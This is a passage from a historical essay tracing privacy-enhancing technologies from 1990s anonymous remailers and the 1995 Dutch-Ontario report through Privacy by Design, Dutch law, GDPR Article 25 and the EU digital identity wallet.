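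By 1997 some remailers did not need such a table. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the sender encrypts a message in several layers and sends it through a chain of remailers. Each remailer removes one layer and learns only where to send the message next, so a single honest remailer is enough to protect the sender. For replies, a server can store an encrypted block that leads back to the user through a similar chain. These systems were much harder to use than anon.penet.fi, whose simplicity had made it the most popular remailer. Goldberg and colleagues also wrote that complaints about junk mail and harassment put so much pressure on operators that new remailers had trouble finding a host.

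### Who wanted the technology

Few organisations adopted PETs in the years after the report. In 2001, Borking and Raab cited an estimate that fewer than 0.1% of data systems in the Netherlands used them. They expected the new Dutch data protection act and growing demand for security to change this. The Dutch government also planned to become an early customer, with a budget of 25 million guilders a year, an eighth of what Hustinx had thought a nationwide introduction would cost per year.

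Products for individuals did badly as well. In 1999 Zero-Knowledge Systems, a company in Montreal, launched Freedom, which let people browse the web and send email under as many as five pseudonyms. The company could not match the pseudonyms to its users, so nobody could force it to identify them as the Finnish police had forced Helsingius to do. Cavoukian called it the "Mercedes-Benz" of its industry. The company shut Freedom down in October 2001, apparently because too few people subscribed and its business strategy had changed. SafeWeb, which offered a simpler service, closed to the public soon afterwards, and one of the oldest providers never had more than 17,000 paying subscribers.

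Stalder concluded that there was no consumer market for privacy, even though most people told pollsters they cared about it. One explanation was that people who give their details to a website get what they want within seconds, while any harm comes much later and may never be noticeable. Stalder compared this with catalytic converters, which few drivers would have bought if they had remained an expensive extra for people who cared about the environment. Cost was another problem, because services like Freedom send all their users' traffic through their own computers and become more expensive to run as they grow.

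These failures are weaker evidence against the 1995 report than they may seem, because the regulators wanted organisations to build anonymity into their systems, whereas Freedom was something individuals had to buy to protect themselves from systems without it. The comparison with catalytic converters even supports the regulators' first recommendation, for design standards that would apply to everyone.

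Organisations' reluctance is a more serious problem for the report. Shostack (2002), in *Toward Technology for Data Protection*, observed that the many designs in the scientific literature had not led to successful products, and that organisations seemed more willing to pay for technology that let them keep using customer data in some of the ways they were used to. This is close to what the regulators had guessed in 1995. Cavoukian (2007), in *Access & Privacy Excellence… 20 Years in the Making*, still maintained that the technologies were ready and that organisations only needed "the will to implement them". If that had been true for twelve years, more education would probably not have created the will, because many organisations had a use for the data.

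### The 2003 workshop

In July 2003, the European Commission invited 39 experts to Brussels to discuss PETs. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, described the meeting in *Commission workshop on Privacy Enhancing Technology* (2003). Two of its member groups were among those invited.

Borking defended PETs as the most suitable way to prevent organisations from linking databases, because a person can have a separate pseudo-identity for each organisation. He then presented a theory of privacy choices made by machines, which Stephan Goldberg, a representative of Swedish business, sharply attacked. Goldberg thought the theory reflected the "typical idea of engineers that law is simple" and therefore easy to implement in technology.

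The objection is strong where the law requires judgement. A program can check whether a shop has stated a purpose for collecting names, but it cannot easily decide whether that purpose is legitimate or whether collecting names is excessive for it. Borking and Raab had partly accepted this two years earlier, when they wrote that introducing PETs was also a "normative and evaluative" job and that lawyers and technologists would have to work together to translate legal requirements into specifications. The objection is much weaker against separate pseudonyms. People still have to decide which databases should stay apart, but after that the software does not have to interpret the law.

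The experts also disagreed about how much to insist on anonymity. Stephanie Perrin, who had worked on Canada's privacy legislation as an official and later on Freedom at Zero-Knowledge, considered anonymity the core of any privacy law. She regretted that people now associated PETs with weaker measures such as opt-out boxes and cookie managers. She acknowledged that Freedom and similar products had failed in the market, and argued that the Commission should therefore help develop them.

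Hustinx also thought it useful to promote the use of partial data that do not identify anyone. He found a legal basis for this in Article 17 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risks. He said people too easily dismissed the article as old-fashioned because it stressed security, when it also prevented unlawful collection. The regulators had complained in 1995 that organisations mistook security for privacy, and Hustinx was now using a security rule to argue that organisations should collect less data.

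## From the report to Privacy by Design and the law

After 1995, Cavoukian in Canada expanded the report's idea into a programme for whole organisations, while Borking and his colleagues in the Netherlands tried to get it into Dutch and European law.

### Where the two terms came from

In a 2009 history of her work, Cavoukian wrote of the 1995 paper that "we coined the term 'PETs'". The claim is plausible if she meant naming a whole class of technologies, but the words were already in use. Internet engineers had published standards for encrypted email under the title "Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail" since 1987. The Dutch team did not treat the phrase as a fixed term, and in Volume II they switched between "privacy technology", "privacy techniques" and "privacy enchancing technology", repeating the misspelling several times. Cavoukian's "we" covers both offices, and it is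 unclear from the text which of them thought of the name.

Cavoukian also wrote that she developed the term "Privacy by Design" in the 1990s. In her own list of the office's papers, the earliest dated use is in the title of a talk she gave at a cryptography workshop in Toronto on 10 November 2000, "Privacy by Design: Building Trust into Technology". None of the ten earlier publications on the list has the phrase in its title, although she may have used it in speeches or inside a text. The idea was older. Bellotti and Sellen, whom Borking and Raab cite, had published *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Environments* in 1993. Borking also used Cavoukian's phrase early. When his second term at the Dutch regulator ended in late 2001, he asked for a symposium instead of a farewell reception, and its title was "Privacy by design", according to an interview by Mom.

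### From PETs to PETs Plus

By 2009 Cavoukian was defining PETs by three aims: to minimise the use of personal data, to maximise security and to empower individuals. Only the first was in the 1995 definition. She still pointed out that strong encryption of detailed customer records does little to minimise data. But a technology could now qualify in several ways, and she called P3P, which does not limit what data a website collects, a "quintessential PET".

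That year Cavoukian proposed a further change, in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Moving Forward from PETs to PETs Plus* (2009). She argued that people had come to think of PETs as tools for individuals, such as cookie blockers and encryption programs, and that their functions had barely expanded in a decade. "PETs Plus" would also serve the system owner's goals, including security, surveillance and fraud detection. She called this "positive-sum" because the owner would benefit without making the individual worse off.

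Cavoukian's complaint fits the products of the 1990s better than it fits the 1995 report, since the Dutch team had always allowed for an identity protector inside an organisation's own system. However, she did take a new approach to the goals of a system's owner. The regulators had asked organisations to justify their need for a name, while Cavoukian offered to help them reach their goals with less damage to privacy. She also accepted that people might take little or no part in the process, whereas the regulators had wanted people to decide for themselves whether a system reveals their identity. In her example, a company attaches its privacy policy to each item of data, and software enforces the policy wherever the data go.

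Cavoukian recommended software that hides the identities of people in video surveillance footage until the police need them as evidence. This resembles an identity protector with a trusted third party and is better for passers-by than ordinary footage. But the cameras still record everyone, and the recommendation leaves out the question of whether they need to. In a text on what she called "radical pragmatism", the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario denied that the approach meant accepting the status quo, and described it as weighing a surveillance technology's proposed benefits along with its harms.

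Cavoukian called the supposed conflict between privacy and other goals a "false dichotomy". She was right in some cases, such as the company in Volume II that logged its calls under daily codes and lost nothing by hiding its employees' names. The conflict is harder to dismiss when a system's owner wants to know more about particular people. For example, a shop that wants to follow each customer's purchases for years will find this harder if customers change their pseudonyms every week.

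### The seven principles

Cavoukian had meanwhile extended Privacy by Design from information technology to business practices, physical design and infrastructure. The Dutch team had said that an information system consists of organisation, personnel, procedures and technology, but then concentrated on the technology. Cavoukian concluded that the organisation was usually the most effective place to start, especially where it had to comply with privacy law. In another text that recalled the 1995 paper, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario named technology and a "culture of privacy" as two ways to protect personal information.

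Her 2009 history lists seven elements of the approach, including the "adoption and integration" of PETs and qualified privacy leadership. By August of that year she had replaced the list with seven "foundational principles", which included neither of those two elements. The table compares the final principles with the 1995 volumes.

| Principle | Source in the 1995 volumes |
|---|---|
| Proactive, not reactive | Clear: designers should ask what data a system needs before they build it |
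| Privacy as the default setting | Partial: the Dutch team wanted telephone numbers blocked by default, but did not make this a general rule |
| Privacy embedded into design | Clear: the identity protector is part of the system |
| Full functionality: positive-sum, not zero-sum | Partial: the Dutch team asked how a system could work "effectively and efficiently" without identities, but did not promise to serve all of its owner's goals |
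| End-to-end security over the whole life of the data | Weak: the regulators valued security, but their complaint was that organisations stopped there |
| Visibility and transparency | Partial: people have a right to know who holds their data, and the identity protector reports when it reveals an identity, but nobody outside has to verify the system |
| Respect for user privacy | Clear: users can set the identity protector to reveal their identity only to providers they choose |

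Every principle has at least some precedent, but none is specifically about the report's main question, whether the system needs to know who the user is. That question reappears in Cavoukian's explanation of the default setting, where she wrote that designers should begin with interactions that do not identify anyone, and should make people as hard to identify, observe and link as possible. This is close to the 1995 argument. It also draws partly on the work of a group of privacy commissioners that she chaired in 2005 and 2006, which drew up a "Global Privacy Standard". She described it as the first such instrument to name data minimisation explicitly as a universal principle.

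The broader version was much easier to agree on. In October 2010, at their international conference in Jerusalem, the world's privacy commissioners passed a resolution recognising Privacy by Design as an essential component of privacy protection. They encouraged organisations to adopt the seven principles and invited one another to promote them in policy and legislation. The resolution was not binding, but it was a large change from the silence Cavoukian remembered in Brussels, although the commissioners had not endorsed quite the same idea.

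### Can an engineer use the principles?

Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, then at the University of Leuven, argued in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) that the principles were too vague for engineers to build from. Some of the explanations used the term "privacy by design" to define privacy by design. An organisation could also collect any data it liked, add a notice and some settings, and claim to have followed the principles. The researchers concluded that engineers have to start with data minimisation, because no later safeguard removes the risk created by collecting the data.

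One of their examples was road pricing. In their design, a device in the car calculates the bill and sends the operator only the total, whereas the obvious design sends the operator the car's location and lets it calculate the bill. To stop drivers from cheating, the device also sends cryptographic commitments, which are sealed values that it cannot change afterwards. The operator photographs some cars at random and asks each device to open the one commitment that covers that place and time. This shows the operator whether the driver left that stretch of road off the bill, but nothing else about the journey. On Highway 407, by contrast, even the anonymous account leaves the operator with a record of trips under one number.

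Like Volume II, their method starts with the data that the system's purpose requires. They added a step that the Dutch team had largely missed, in which the engineer lists who might attack the system and what those people could infer from the remaining data. This step would have revealed the weakness in the report's appendix on medical records.

Cavoukian does not seem to have answered the three researchers directly. Her closest reply was her work with the standards body OASIS, where from 2012 she and the Canadian academic Dawn Jutla led a committee that turned the principles into documentation for software engineers. This met part of the objection, since engineers would have to record how they had applied each principle. But a team could still build an unnecessary database and document it. Her instruction to begin with interactions that identify nobody is a better answer, and it would have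 been stronger as a separate principle, placed first.

In early 2023 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 31700, a standard on privacy by design for consumer goods and services. The regulators had asked for international design standards 27 years earlier, in 1995. They had wanted an obligation, but the standard is voluntary and sets only the "high-level requirements" named in its title.

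### The Dutch route into law

The Registratiekamer issued a revised edition of the original report. Borking and Raab attribute this edition to Hes and Borking and date it to 1998. A library catalogue entry instead credits the Registratiekamer and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and gives the date as August 2000, which may be the date of a reprint. The passages Borking and Raab cite suggest that the method stayed the same.

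The more important change was in the law. The Netherlands adopted Article 17 of the EU's 1995 directive, the security rule that Hustinx cited at the 2003 workshop, as Article 13 of its Personal Data Protection Act. Two members of parliament, Scheltema-de Nie and Wagenaar, had a sentence added. According to Borking and Raab, it says that the security measures should also "avoid unnecessary collection and the further processing of personal data". The Dutch Minister of Justice told the upper house that the addition would provide "a legal foundation for the application of PETs", and gave the removal of identifying characteristics as an example. The British act of 1998 implemented the same EU article without such a sentence.

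The act came into force on 1 September 2001. That year Borking explained its consequences to Dutch auditors and IT specialists in the journal Compact. An organisation that removed everything that could directly or indirectly identify people would no longer hold personal data, so the act would not apply to it, which gave organisations an incentive to anonymise their data. Where an organisation did need personal data, its duty depended on the state of the technology, the cost and the risk. The regulator preferred technical measures to organisational ones because they are harder to evade, and Borking and Raab expected that in more and more cases organisations would need PETs to reach a suitable level of protection.

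The Dutch definition had also grown since 1995. It now covered technology that prevented "unnecessary and/or undesired processing", even where the names remained, and required the system to keep all its functionality. Borking and Raab trace this definition to a 1996 article by Borking. The promise of privacy with full functionality was therefore in the Dutch literature well before Cavoukian made it a principle, although Borking used it to describe a technology, not to settle conflicts of interest.

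The Dutch government continued to promote the idea. In December 2004 KPMG worked with Borking to produce a *White Paper for Decision-Makers* on PETs for the interior ministry. Paul Overbeek, who had taken part in the original study for TNO-FEL, co-wrote it.

Six years later, in his Leiden doctoral thesis *Privacyrecht is Code*, Borking (2010) reported that organisations still hardly used PETs. He conceded that even the amended Article 13 did not expressly require them to consider the technology. Enforcement was also weak. He cited a 2004 KPMG study that found 95% of Dutch organisations broke the act when processing personal data. When he asked managers in four countries whether they would comply better if they risked being caught, they were indifferent. Managers at a Swedish multinational said that years of litigation and a few million euros in damages were negligible compared with the harm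 to the company's reputation.

Borking therefore asked European legislators for much stronger rules:

- Organisations should analyse the privacy risks of a system before they build it, and show the analysis to the regulator.
- They should use PETs by default, and the directive should include privacy by design as a principle.
- Users should always have the option of using services and infrastructure anonymously.
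- The manager directly involved in unlawful processing should be personally liable, and the makers of unsafe systems should face product liability.

The right to anonymous use gives legal form to the 1995 report's argument. The thesis also contains some evidence against the more ambitious idea of turning privacy law into program code. Engineers in PRIME, a European research project, tried to build formal models of data protection law, and without a competent lawyer more than 90% of the output was nonsense. This supports Stephan Goldberg's objection at the 2003 workshop that engineers think law is simple.

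### Article 25 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, made "data protection by design and by default" a legal duty. Under Article 25, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must take appropriate technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, to put data protection principles, such as data minimisation, into effect. The organisation must do this both when it chooses its means of processing and during the processing. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. Regulators can fine it for breaching these duties, up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

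Article 25 does not require anonymity. As under Dutch Article 13, the organisation may take cost, risk and the state of the technology into account and defines its own purpose, so the shop that says it wants to study its customers' habits remains a problem. The duty falls on the organisation that uses a system, and the GDPR only encourages the company that sells it to consider privacy. The regulators had addressed their recommendations to designers, and Borking had wanted to make designers liable.

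Article 11 of the GDPR comes closer to the question in the 1995 report. It says that an organisation whose purpose does not require it to identify people need not collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. This protects designers who leave identities out, but does not require anyone to do so.

The link from the report to Article 25 is only partly documented. The European Commission promoted PETs in a 2007 communication, and in 2010 it announced that it would look at both PETs and "Privacy by Design" for the coming reform. The vocabulary therefore came from the circle of regulators to which Cavoukian and Borking belonged. Article 25's wording has a closer source in a recital of the 1995 directive, which called for measures "both at the time of the design of the processing system" and during processing. That directive was in draft while the two offices were writing their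 report. Borking's proposals resemble parts of the GDPR, which requires impact assessments for risky processing, but other regulators and scholars were asking for similar things. The GDPR mentions neither the report nor Cavoukian. It is fair to say that the report helped create the ideas and terms that legislators drew on, but the evidence does not show that Article 25 derives from it.

### Sidewalk Toronto

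In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, began planning a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. It hired Cavoukian as a privacy consultant, and she insisted that the sensors de-identify data at source, before anyone stored or shared it. In the 1995 report's terms, the identity domain would have ended at the sensor.

Cavoukian resigned in October 2018. Sidewalk Labs had promised to de-identify the data it collected, but said it could not force other companies to do the same and proposed leaving the matter to an independent data trust. Cavoukian expected that some of those companies would then keep identifiable data. She treated the removal of identity as a condition, much as the regulators had in 1995, and left when she could not get it rather than look for a positive-sum compromise. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

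### Pseudonyms and the European wallet

European regulators now use terms similar to the Dutch team's. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. They introduce the "pseudonymisation domain", the setting within which nobody should be able to connect the data to a person, which is nearly the same as the pseudo domain in the 1995 report. The board also stressed that an organisation has to consider what other information people in that domain could use to identify someone.

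The techniques have improved as well. *Aan de slag met Privacy by Design (PbD) en Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (van Willige, Schermer and Hoepman, 2024), a guide for the Dutch justice ministry, covers separate pseudonyms for each service and credentials that prove a single attribute. In one of its invented cases, police, prosecutors, a municipality and health services want to know whether they are dealing with the same person. If the police ask a clinic about someone by name, they reveal their interest in that person, even if the clinic has never heard of them. A technique called private set intersection lets two organisations find the names they have in common without showing each other the rest. But van Willige and colleagues warn that a match is still sensitive, since it reveals that the person is in the other organisation's files. They also warn that a privacy-friendly design does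 not make a system necessary or desirable.

The largest current test is the European digital identity wallet, an app that every EU member state must offer by the end of 2026. It will let people prove, for instance, that they are over 18 without giving their name, as the Dutch team had imagined people doing to get half-price travel at 65. The 2024 regulation behind the wallet requires it to support techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the user. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell that two uses came from the same person.

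The dispute is about how credentials are signed. In the Commission's technical framework, the issuing authority uses an ordinary signature rather than a blind one, so a shop and the authority can identify a customer by comparing records. The framework's main remedy is to give each person many copies of the credential, each to be used once. Two shops then see different signatures, but the authority has still seen all of them. In June 2024 a group of cryptographers, including Troncoso and Hoepman, told the Commission that this did not meet the regulation's requirement, and recommended anonymous credentials, which descend from Chaum's work in the 1980s.

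One practical obstacle was that the secure chips in most phones do not support the kinds of signature these credentials use. In July 2025 Google released software that avoids this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the phone prove that it holds a validly signed credential without showing the signature. The authority can keep signing in the ordinary way, and it still cannot recognise the credential when a shop reports it.
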